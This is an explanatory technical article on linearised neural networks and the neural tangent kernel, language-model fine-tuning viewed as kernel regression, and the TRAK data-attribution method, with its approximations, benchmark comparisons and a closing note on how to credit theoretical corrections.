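A linearised network uses the original network's outputs and gradients at one point in parameter space and nothing else about it. For an input x and chosen parameters θ₀, it outputs

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The linearised network is linear in its parameters but usually not in its input, so a linearised image classifier's output can still depend on a photograph in complicated ways.

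For f = uv around u = v = 1, the linearised network is u + v − 1, and its error is exactly (u − 1)(v − 1). The error is 0.01 at u = v = 1.1 and 1 at u = v = 2, so moving ten times as far from u = v = 1 makes it a hundred times larger.

### Training with a fixed kernel

Suppose we train on examples xᵢ with targets yᵢ, using the squared loss ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² summed over the examples. To first order, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the output on any input x by

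−η Σ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). The more similar two inputs are according to K, the more an error on one changes the output on the other. The equation holds for any network, but in a real network the gradients change as the parameters move, so K changes too.

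In the linearised network K stays fixed, and we can solve for the whole course of training. If the steps are small, the errors on the training examples after time t are e^(−ηKt) times the errors at the start, where K now stands for the matrix of kernel values between training examples. Patterns in the data that belong to large eigenvalues of this matrix are learned first. If the matrix is invertible, training ends with

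f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)·K⁻¹·(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the output at θ₀, X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts from similarities to the training examples.

The two-weight network shows the effect of a changing kernel. When training starts at u = v = 1 with a single target of 4, the linearised network's kernel K stays at 2 and its error halves by ηt = 0.35. In the real network, K rises from 2 to 8 during training and the error halves by ηt = 0.20. The real network reaches the target at u = v = 2. The linearised network reaches it at u = v = 2.5, where the real network would output 6.25.

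### The infinite-width theorem

A wider version of the same network behaves much more like its linear approximation. Take n pairs of weights, draw each weight from a standard Gaussian distribution, and let the output be

f = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ)/√n.

Its kernel is the average of uᵢ² + vᵢ², which is close to 2 for any random draw if n is large. To raise the linearised output by 1, gradient descent changes each uᵢ by only about vᵢ/(2√n) and each vᵢ by about uᵢ/(2√n). With 10,000 pairs, that is half a percent of the partner weight. These small changes add up in the output, but the linear approximation's error is only f₀/(4n) and the kernel changes by only (2f₀ + ½)/n, both of which vanish as n grows.

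Jacot and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in deep, fully connected networks. The weights start as independent standard Gaussians, and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of its number of inputs. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the non-linearity and the variance of the starting weights. Under squared loss, it then stays at that limit throughout any fixed period of training. The proof assumes infinitesimal steps and a smooth non-linearity, which excludes ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues thought smoothness was probably not essential.

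Lee and colleagues extended the result to finite step sizes. The smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, κ_min, must be positive, and the learning rate must be below 2/(κ_min + κ_max), where κ_max is the largest eigenvalue. With high probability over the random starting weights, the outputs of the network and its linearised version then differ by at most a constant times 1/√n throughout training, where n is the width. Most networks instead build the division by √n into their starting weights, and for them the same result requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n.

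Under these conditions a network learns no new features (input patterns that its hidden units respond to). Training changes each hidden unit's activation less as the width grows, so the units respond to almost the same random patterns after training as before. Training only finds a useful way to combine these responses. The theory is therefore most accurate for networks in which there is the least to interpret in individual units.

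Lee and colleagues found close agreement between finite-width networks and their linearised versions. A network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 photographs of horses and planes, closely matched its linearised version in outputs, loss and even individual weights. A residual network with 1,024 channels per layer behaved similarly on all of CIFAR-10. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in this regime. But they had deliberately used small learning rates, and the gap between a network and its linearised version grew with the size of the dataset. In *Is deeper better?* (2020), the test error of a wide network approached that of the kernel only when the learning rate was small enough, and larger learning rates led to feature learning.

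### How far the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel while training a ResNet20 normally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three epochs, then more slowly and steadily. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown was not just the result of smaller steps late in training.

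They then trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it there, and trained only the linearised version. Linearising after three or four epochs cut the test error by at least two thirds compared with linearising at the random start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched 200 epochs of full training. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a linearised network starts with the accuracy the real one has already reached.

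Fort and colleagues also separated the effect of large steps from that of finite width by continuing to train the real network from each of the same points, at the lowest learning rate that still let it converge. In the first few epochs, the real network still did better than the linearised one, so even very small steps would not have made the approximation accurate then. The advantage disappeared after those epochs.

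In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) asked whether a linearised network could still be useful when its accuracy did not match the real network's. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs using the kernel's eigenfunctions to create a series of two-class tasks. In theory, these tasks become harder for a linearised network as the eigenvalue falls. The order of difficulty was the same for real networks, which also took longer to train and moved further from their starting weights on the harder tasks. In a second series, where a flat boundary separated the two classes, the order of difficulty for convolutional networks again matched the kernel's.

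Linearised and real networks often reached very different accuracies. The linearised networks did better on the eigenfunction tasks and much worse on the flat-boundary tasks. On the ordinary task of telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, some real networks did much better than their linearised versions, mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, the networks could fit the data without their weights changing much, so the linear approximation stayed accurate. A linearised network can therefore help rank tasks by difficulty, but it is a poor predictor of a real network's accuracy on any of them.

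### A gap that widens with more data

A linearised network might still be a reasonable model of the real one if it were always worse by the same few percentage points. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested whether the gap is constant by measuring how fast test error falls as the training set grows. In many settings the error is roughly proportional to m^(−β), where m is the number of training examples, and a larger β means the error falls faster as data is added.

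They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and compared it with several fixed kernels. They used the scaling from the theorem, the same optimiser for the network and the kernels, and a learning rate at which training on the kernels converges. At infinite width, the network and the kernels taken at its random initialisation would be equivalent, so the differences between them come from finite width. The last column of the table is calculated from β.

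| Model | β | Factor by which ten times more data divides the error |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0.307 | 2.0 |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 1.6 |
| Kernel of the real network at its random start | 0.185 | 1.5 |
| Kernel of the network after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 1.3 |
| Kernel of the network after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 1.3 |

The real network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate, removed momentum or used the whole dataset at every step. It also kept its advantage at a quarter (β = 0.276) and sixteen times (β = 0.279) the original width. With a fixed training set of 4,000 images, the real network first improved as they widened it, then got worse as its error moved towards that of the infinite-width kernel, as the theorem implies it eventually must. The infinite-width limit therefore performed worse here than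 a network of ordinary width.

The kernels in the last two rows of the table come from trained networks. Unlike a linearised network, these models leave out f₀, the output that the network had already learned, and keep only the network's gradients as features. A kernel taken from a trained network and fitted to the same training images was nearly as accurate as the network itself. But a network trained on more data develops a better kernel, which a model using a kernel fixed after 64,000 images can't do.

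Vyas and colleagues also disputed the idea that the kernel settles into a slower phase after the first epochs. They took kernels at successive moments in training and plotted their test error on logarithmic axes. The error hardly changed for about half an epoch, then fell at a constant slope through most of training. A decline like this looks fast and then slow on ordinary axes, so the measurements of Fort and colleagues can be correct without there being two distinct phases. Either way, the kernel changes during training. Vyas and colleagues tested only two-class image tasks and don't claim that every dataset and architecture behaves like this.

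### Expanding around trained parameters

Researchers improved the approximation by expanding the network around trained weights θ₀ instead of random starting weights. The linear model's features are then gradients that training has shaped.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a reason why this often works. During training, the kernel's alignment with the function the network is learning grows much more than its alignment with other functions. A linear model can then represent that function, or a similar one, with a smaller change in the parameters, and the linear approximation is more accurate for smaller changes. But the change in the kernel doesn't always help. When they trained a ResNet18 on one of the harder eigenfunction tasks, a linear model based on the trained kernel learned faster than one based on the random kernel but had much lower test accuracy. The kernel had adapted to the training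 labels in a way that did not carry over to new images.

Such an expansion suits fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model and usually moves the parameters only a little. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists about ten methods from 2021 onwards that linearise pretrained networks, for purposes such as learning a series of tasks or combining several fine-tuned models. Attribution methods such as TRAK also expand around trained weights.

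### Is language-model fine-tuning linear?

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) replaced the theorem's assumption of random starting weights with an assumption about the task. They call a task natural for a pretrained model if, before any fine-tuning, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's outputs goes to zero on every example as the model becomes infinitely wide. This means that a wide enough model could already do the task. They proved that fine-tuning on a natural task is linear and leaves the gradients nearly unchanged, if the outputs stay finite as the width grows and fine-tuning can still change them.

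The prompt matters for this assumption. RoBERTa, the model in the experiments, was pretrained to fill in missing words. If "It was ___" follows a film review, the model can classify the review by choosing between "great" and "terrible", which resembles its pretraining task. The more traditional approach adds a new output layer, and the model can't do the task until that layer has been trained.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, repeating each experiment on five random samples of the data. They then fitted a kernel regression to the same examples, using the pretrained model's kernel. The table shows average test accuracies, in percent, for some of the tasks with 64 examples per class and ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

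| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| The same, with another dataset (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Similar accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning itself was linear, so Malladi and colleagues checked that separately. They inserted the fine-tuned parameters into the linearised model and measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning it reproduced. They also compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning. By their criteria, 8 of the 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. The criteria were lenient. For example, the linearised model had to reproduce only half of the improvement. They say they chose the thresholds by hand.

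Their theory suggests that the failures occurred because the prompt did not make the task resemble pretraining. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, and those for MNLI and SNLI could produce ungrammatical sentences. This explanation fits the theory's assumption, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results. Better evidence is that removing the prompt altogether widened the gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been only 3.

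The learning rate also affects whether fine-tuning is linear. Kernel regression did well on AG News, but fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, was not linear there. The researchers suggest that very small steps could solve the task, but that the learning rate with the best accuracy was too large for the linear approximation to hold. Their theory covers only the early stage of training with Adam, when each update depends mainly on the signs of the gradients. The experiments also used one fairly small model and very few examples, so they don't establish that the long fine-tuning runs of current language models are linear.

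If fine-tuning is linear, LoRA should have nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, as long as the matrices it adds aren't too small. This prediction did hold up in the experiments, where LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracies on several tasks.

More recent work has tried to make fine-tuning linear instead of assuming that it is. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained parameters, the same penalty that damping adds to an influence function. They prove that, under squared loss and if the outputs change at a bounded rate near θ₀, the parameters stay within a distance of θ₀ proportional to the initial error and to 1/λ throughout training.

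The penalty can also keep the network from fitting its target. Suppose the two-weight network again starts at u = v = 1 with a target of 4, and λ = 10. The real network settles at u = v = 1.30 and the linearised one at 1.25, much closer together than the 2 and 2.5 they reach without the penalty. But the real network's output is only 1.69, far short of the target. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also warn that too strong a penalty can make fine-tuning less effective.

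Their guarantee for the outputs is weaker than the one for the parameters. The bound on the difference between the fine-tuned and linearised outputs grows as training continues, and even an extremely large λ doesn't bring it to zero. In their LoRA experiments, when the linear approximation was good, properties of the kernel before fine-tuning correlated strongly with how well the model later adapted. That supports using the kernel to choose which layers to fine-tune, but they accept that fine-tuning without the penalty isn't always linear.

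### Which parts of the theorem still apply

The closed-form solution that Lee and colleagues derived for the linearised network also applies when the network is linearised around pretrained parameters. The derivation doesn't depend on width or random weights, so the solution is exact for a linear model around any θ₀, given squared loss and small steps.

The formula for the limiting kernel describes networks with random weights, so it does not apply to pretrained models. For these, researchers have to compute the kernel from the model's gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite the heavy computation this requires as a reason for testing only one model on small datasets.

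There is also no longer a guarantee that the real network will follow the linear one. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites the theorem for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, but only empirical support for pretrained language models. Other papers more or less assume linearity. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025), for instance, infers it from how little the parameters move during fine-tuning. Small movement isn't enough, because the gradients must also stay nearly constant over the distance moved. The theorem by Malladi and colleagues restores a guarantee of this kind, but it again needs infinite width. It also requires the task to be natural in the limit, which nobody can verify for a finite model.

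It is much easier to check the approximation on a model that has already been fine-tuned. The linearised output at the new parameters is just the original output plus one product of the gradient with the change in parameters, and it can be compared with the model's real output. A close match shows that the approximation held for that run and those inputs, but not that it would hold for a longer run or for a model retrained from random weights.

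## Data attribution with networks linearised after training

Statisticians have known since 1981 how to estimate the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression without refitting it. TRAK applies that estimate to deep networks by linearising them first. Park and colleagues introduced TRAK in 2023, in a paper that also proposed the linear datamodelling score (LDS), and designed TRAK to do well on that score. The name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", where the after kernel is the neural tangent kernel of the trained network.

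### From a network to a logistic regression

TRAK starts by choosing which output of the network to explain. For a classifier that gives the correct class a probability p, it uses the log-odds,

f = log(p/(1 − p)).

The usual loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression. The equality is exact for any number of classes, because f is the log-odds of the correct class against all the others together. For a language model that fills in missing words, TRAK treats each word as a separate classification and adds up the log-odds.

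Park and colleagues give two reasons, separate from the algebra, for linearising the log-odds instead of the loss. First, they argue that the loss is too strongly curved. When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, the loss falls by only 0.009, while the log-odds rise by 2.3. Second, they cite earlier experiments and theory in which the log-odds of retrained models were close to a sum of contributions from the training examples. The LDS assumes such a sum, so log-odds are a suitable output for that test.

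The next step is to replace f with its first-order Taylor approximation around the trained parameters. The gradient of f on each training example then serves as that example's input, and training becomes a logistic regression with one input feature per network parameter.

Park and colleagues argue for this step by analogy, because the infinite-width theorem describes networks near their random starting weights, while TRAK linearises them around their trained weights. They cite experiments in which tangent kernels approximated finite networks well, including work by Malladi and colleagues on language-model fine-tuning. They suggest that a network's features change quickly early in training and hardly at all later, and that TRAK models only the later stage.

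The ablations show the gradients contain useful information. With features from the last layer alone, the LDS fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10) and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. But good features don't guarantee that a retrained network will behave as the linear model predicts.

### Compressing the gradients

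A logistic regression with millions of inputs is too large to work with, so TRAK multiplies every gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to k numbers. Park and colleagues used k between 1,000 and 20,000. They justify the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection approximately preserves the distances between vectors in a fixed set, with high probability, if k is large enough. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

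The lemma is correct, but TRAK also inverts a matrix built from the compressed gradients, and preserving distances doesn't guarantee that the inverse is preserved. Suppose two directions have curvatures 100 and 1, and a gradient of length 1 lies entirely along the second. Its influence on itself is 1² ÷ 1 = 1. If we compress to one dimension by adding the two coordinates, the gradient still has length 1, but the curvature becomes 101, so the influence drops to 1² ÷ 101, or about 0.01.

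*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without damping, the projection preserves every influence score exactly if it keeps all the directions that have curvature. This requires the projected dimension k to be at least the rank of the curvature matrix. If the projection loses any of these directions, no bound on relative error holds for all gradients. In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is usually close to the number of examples.

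TRAK uses no damping, and its k is usually well below that number. Park and colleagues set k to 20,000 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and to 4,000 for 50,000 QNLI examples. The negative result concerns the worst case, so the scores may still be good for typical gradients.

Hu and colleagues prove that, with damping, k has to grow only with the effective dimension, which is the sum of h/(h + λ) over all directions, where h is a direction's curvature and λ is the damping strength. A matrix with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.0001 has rank 3, but its effective dimension is 2.00 when λ = 0.01. A test gradient can have a part in directions where the training data have no curvature. This part doesn't affect the true influence, but compression lets some of it leak into the score, and the leak shrinks only as 1/√k.

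A larger k improves preservation, but Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose with k at first and then fell. They suggested that compression also acts as regularisation. Leverage gives a reason to expect this effect. When the uncompressed gradients are linearly independent, the linear model can fit every training example perfectly, and each has a leverage of 1. After compression to k numbers, the average leverage among n examples is k/n. The projection therefore has some of the same effect as damping, and k must be tuned.

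Later methods have tried to use the structure of the gradients or the curvature to choose what to keep when compressing. Li, Le and Xu (2026), in *LoRIF*, call random projection the most popular way to scale up influence methods, but note that good attribution needs a large projection dimension k, which increases storage. By exploiting the low-rank structure of gradients, they matched or exceeded the quality of LoGRA, one of the projection methods, with up to 20 times less storage. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) projects gradients onto directions taken from EK-FAC's curvature estimates.

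### The leave-one-out formula and the terms TRAK drops

Let φ(z) be the compressed gradient of the test example, φᵢ that of training example i, and Φ the matrix with one row for each training example. Daryl Pregibon's formula for logistic regression estimates the contribution of example i to the output on z as

φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) ÷ (1 − hᵢ).

R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and hᵢ is the example's leverage. The formula comes from removing the example and taking a single Newton step from the old solution. The factor 1 − pᵢ measures how badly the model still fits the example.

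Park and colleagues tested each term on CIFAR-2, with k = 2,000.

| Version of the formula | LDS |
|---|---|
| Complete formula | 0.430 |
| Without leverage | 0.403 |
| Without R | 0.499 |
| Without R or leverage (the version they adopted) | 0.499 |
| Adopted version without 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Adopted version without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The complete formula scored 0.430, and the adopted version scored 0.499. The improvement came from dropping R, which the derivation does not justify. The resulting formula takes its matrix from linear regression and its error term from logistic regression, so it is not the leave-one-out formula for either. The paper also offers a second derivation, from the influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix, but that matrix would contain R too.

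The theory still supplied the most important part. Without the inverse matrix, TRAK is a weighted dot product of gradients and scores almost nothing.

The two-weight network f = uv shows how compression and leverage work. It has a squared loss, so R disappears and the prediction error replaces 1 − pᵢ. At u = v = 1, the output has the gradient (1, 1) on both training examples, so the uncompressed matrix has rank one and no inverse. Because the rank is one, each gradient can be compressed to a single number, s, using any random weights that don't sum to zero. The matrix becomes 2s², which is invertible, and s cancels out of the score.

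The output is 0.5 below the target of 1.5, so without the leverage term TRAK predicts that removing this example will lower the output by ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The leverage is ½, and dividing by 1 − ½ gives the true change, 0.5. Dropping the leverage term halves the scores of both examples but doesn't change their order.

Something similar probably happened on CIFAR-2. With 10,000 images and k = 2,000, the average leverage is 0.2. If most images are close to that average, the leverage term multiplies every score by about the same number, which has almost no effect on a rank correlation.

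### Averaging and thresholding

TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. This reduces training noise and brings TRAK closer to an estimator that averages leave-one-out effects over many random subsets. On CIFAR-2, using 100 models instead of one raised the LDS from 0.096 to about 0.5.

Park and colleagues made two further choices because they improved the results. They average 1 − pᵢ separately from the rest of the formula and multiply the two averages, which raised the LDS from 0.416 to 0.499. They also use every model to score every example, including examples outside that model's training subset. The leave-one-out formula doesn't apply to those examples, but including them gave marginally better results.

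Finally, TRAK can shrink all the scores towards zero and set the small ones to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few training examples. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the highest LDS on the models already trained to compute the scores. On ImageNet, they kept 1,000 scores per test image because a class has about 1,300 training images. This step helped on these two tasks but not on the two-class ones.

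CIFAR-2 was the main test bed while the method was being designed, so the method's results there partly reflect the selection of design choices that worked on that dataset. The other tasks are a better test of the whole method, although they don't show that each choice was right.

### Scores and costs in 2023

The table compares TRAK with datamodels, an earlier method that trains thousands of models on random subsets of the training data and fits one score per training example to the models' outputs. Times are in minutes on one A100 GPU and include training the models.

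| Task | TRAK: models | TRAK: minutes | TRAK: LDS | Datamodels: minutes | Datamodels: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

Datamodels can overtake TRAK if they have enough models, so the advantage is in computation.

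Influence functions scored only 0.037 on CIFAR-10 and 0.114 on QNLI, but Park and colleagues computed them for the last layer alone, because with more layers the solver diverged or ran out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer too, the two methods had nearly the same LDS on QNLI, about 0.19. Much of TRAK's lead over influence functions therefore seems to come from using gradients from the whole network.

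### Later comparisons

By 2025 TRAK was no longer the most accurate method, since MAGIC predicted the results of retraining on CIFAR-10 far better.

TRAK had more trouble with language models. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so only the fine-tuning documents could have taught the model these facts. For each fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that appeared among the N highest-scoring ones. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90 percent. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10 percent, while EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding irrelevant documents written in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's share almost to zero.

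Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability a language model gives the next token. A model that has learned a fact predicts its key tokens with confidence, so the factor is close to zero for exactly the tokens that state the fact. Removing it consistently helped TRAK. It also helped EK-FAC and the plain gradient dot product, and all three methods improved on a separate benchmark that retrains the model. When they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the dot product, which uses no inverse matrix, went from finding 1 percent of the documents to finding all of them in one of the harder settings.

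This contradicts the ablation on CIFAR-2, where removing 1 − pᵢ lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.391. Differences in how the models were trained may explain the contradiction. Park and colleagues averaged 1 − pᵢ over models that had each seen only part of the data, so the average partly reflects how hard an example is for a model that never trained on it. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the whole dataset, so 1 − p can be tiny because the model memorised the document. This is the leverage problem again, and TRAK drops the term that would compensate for it.

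### How much error each step adds

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed the approximations one at a time. They compared two extremes, a test example identical to the training example and one unrelated to it. In the table, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of parameters, and B is the length of the true parameter vector, which they expect to be much larger than 1. The table omits logarithmic and other slowly growing factors.

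| Quantity | Identical example | Unrelated example |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearisation, at most | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula, at most | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| Factor by which compression shrinks the score | k/d | √(k/d) |

The leave-one-out formula adds negligible error, but the error from linearisation can be as large as the influence itself, so a score's size and exact rank are unreliable. The linearised scores still distinguish identical examples from unrelated ones, because an identical example scores about B times higher.

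Compression narrows that gap because it shrinks the large scores more than the small ones. Tong and colleagues conclude that k has to be much larger than d/B² to preserve the gap. If TRAK averages the complete scores of M models, it is enough for Mk to be that large.

They checked this in two experiments. The first simulated a three-class problem with 200 parameters. The "gap" column is the 5th percentile of scores for identical examples divided by the 95th percentile for unrelated ones, so a value above 1 means the two groups hardly overlap. The second used CIFAR-10 to rank 100 training images by their influence on each of 100 test images. The last two columns compare these rankings with those from exact leave-one-out retraining.

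| Scores | Gap, simulation | Correct top image, CIFAR-10 | Overlap of top ten, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.66 | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Linearised | 1.49 | 74 of 100 | 77% |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 | 75 of 100 | 77% |
| Compressed to 75% of d | 1.42 | 68 of 100 | 58% |
| Compressed to 50% of d | 1.11 | 44 of 100 | 47% |
| Compressed to 25% of d | 0.89 | 26 of 100 | 34% |

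Two unrelated rankings would share 10 percent of their top ten, so even the most compressed scores contain some information. But linearisation alone put the top five images in the right order for only 6 of the 100 test images.

Neither experiment used a deep network. The CIFAR-10 model was a logistic regression on 200 features, with 39 percent test accuracy. Its loss is convex, and only the log-odds across the ten classes needed linearising.

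The theorems don't cover deep networks either. They assume fewer parameters than training examples, a model that can reproduce the true source of the data, a unique minimum of the linearised problem, and a Hessian whose smallest and largest curvatures are of similar size. Large networks have many more parameters than the theorems allow, and their curvatures cluster near zero. Tong and colleagues outline a version with weight decay for larger models but leave the full theory for later.

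They also state that their conditions on the model hold for networks with one hidden layer and an activation function of bounded slope. That can't be right for ReLU, which has a bounded slope, because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks gives the Hessian a flat direction at every minimum, so its smallest curvature is zero.

For a deep network, the analysis is best read as a warning about compression. Park and colleagues applied TRAK to mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, and set k to 4,000, one 75,000th of d. Whether that is enough depends on B, and nobody knows what value of B would make the condition meaningful for a network outside the theorem.

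### Kernel models that imitate a network

TRAK linearises the network only to compute attribution scores. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead asked how well a kernel model can reproduce a trained network's predictions. They computed the tangent kernel after training, then fitted a linear classifier that takes as input a new example's kernel similarity to every training example. The classifier's output for each class is a sum with one term per training example, and they used those terms as attribution scores.

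The tangent kernel in the theory is an inner product of gradients. Engel and colleagues divided it by the lengths of the gradients, which makes it a cosine. Earlier work had suggested that this spreads the scores more evenly over the training data, and it guarantees that identical inputs have the highest possible similarity, but no theorem about trained networks requires it. They compared the resulting models by the Kendall rank correlation between their probabilities for the correct class, which is the share of pairs of inputs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

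| Kernel | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | BERT on a grammar task |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, normalised | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| Tangent kernel, not normalised | 0.658 | 0.5 |
| Normalised, with random projection | 0.737 | 0.800 |
| Last-layer activations | 0.630 | 0.52 |

Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the normalised kernel scored between 0.70 and 0.88, so the two models ranked 85 to 94 percent of pairs in the same order. Random projection lost little accuracy and cut the computation for ResNet18 from 389 hours to about one hour.

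Most of these differences would not have shown up in test accuracy. Every kernel in the table was within 0.6 percentage points of the original network's accuracy, so a kernel model can be right about as often as the network without giving similar probabilities.

A kernel that matched the network poorly could still trace a behaviour to its source in the training data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same wrong label. They flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. The unnormalised kernel caught 99.97 percent of the poisoned test images with almost no false alarms, although its rank correlation with the network on those images was only 0.125. But the yellow square is easier to match than most real influences, because few of them are as distinctive.

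Engel and colleagues also warn against showing users only the highest-scoring examples. With the normalised kernel, the top examples contributed little compared with the bulk of the training set. TRAK, by contrast, sets all but the highest scores to zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter. Engel and colleagues think their normalisation produced the even spread, so the choice of scaling may determine whether a prediction seems to depend on a few examples or on thousands. They did not retrain networks without the examples in question, which would test whether the predictions actually depend on them.

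### What a user can infer from a score

A user can reasonably infer that the highest-scoring training examples matter as a group. Park and colleagues trained CLIP models, which match images to captions, and picked 100 image–caption pairs to explain. For each pair, they removed the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5 percent of the data, and retrained the model. The normalised similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in the model's representation lowered it by only 0.11.

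The result for mT5-small was similar. Removing the 500 top-scoring passages for each of 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for passages chosen by the keyword formula BM25. Removing every passage annotated as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by 12 percent, though this set was smaller, with about 11,000 passages instead of 18,000.

These experiments don't show that each member of the group matters, or that the group is complete. Yu and colleagues' results with invented facts are a reason for caution when many documents contain the same fact. If a developer deleted only TRAK's top results, most of those documents could remain in the training set.

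The order within the group is not very reliable. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's scores from 100 models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with datamodel scores, even among the examples that datamodels gave a nonzero weight. That is much higher than the 0.03 for last-layer influence functions, but too low to support a claim that one document mattered more than the next on the list.

TRAK's score does not reliably measure the size of an effect. Park and colleagues chose which terms to keep by rank correlation, which ignores size, and Ilyas and Engstrom later found that TRAK's predicted changes were wrong by orders of magnitude. Measuring how much a group of documents matters requires retraining the model without them.

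## How to divide credit between a theory and its repairs

TRAK's formula keeps the inverse matrix from its derivation, drops two of the derivation's other terms, and adds a random projection that came from elsewhere. When such a formula predicts the results of retraining well, it isn't obvious how much credit the theory deserves. Philosophers of science have argued over the same problem in physics, where theories also start from false simplifications that scientists correct later. Some divide the credit according to where a correction came from, and others according to the evidence scientists needed to make it.

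### Corrections that follow from the theory

An idealisation is an assumption that scientists know to be false but adopt because it makes a problem easier. Newton first calculated the orbits of the planets as if the sun stayed still. He later corrected this using the theory he already had. Under his law of gravity the planets also pull on the sun, so the sun and planets all move around a common centre of gravity.

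*Theoretical fertility McMullin-style* (Schindler, 2017) describes two reasons Ernan McMullin gave in 1985 for counting such corrections in a theory's favour. One is that they aren't ad hoc, because they are "suggested by the model itself" and not only by a failed prediction. The other is that they would be unlikely to help unless the simplified model already had roughly the right structure.

The leverage correction to influence functions meets this standard because it follows from the algebra of linear regression. Differentiating through training, as MAGIC does, arguably meets it too, because it drops the assumption that training has converged but keeps the original theory's central idea, the derivative with respect to the data weights. Damping does not meet it, because adding a constant such as 0.01 to the diagonal of the Hessian does not follow from the classical derivation.

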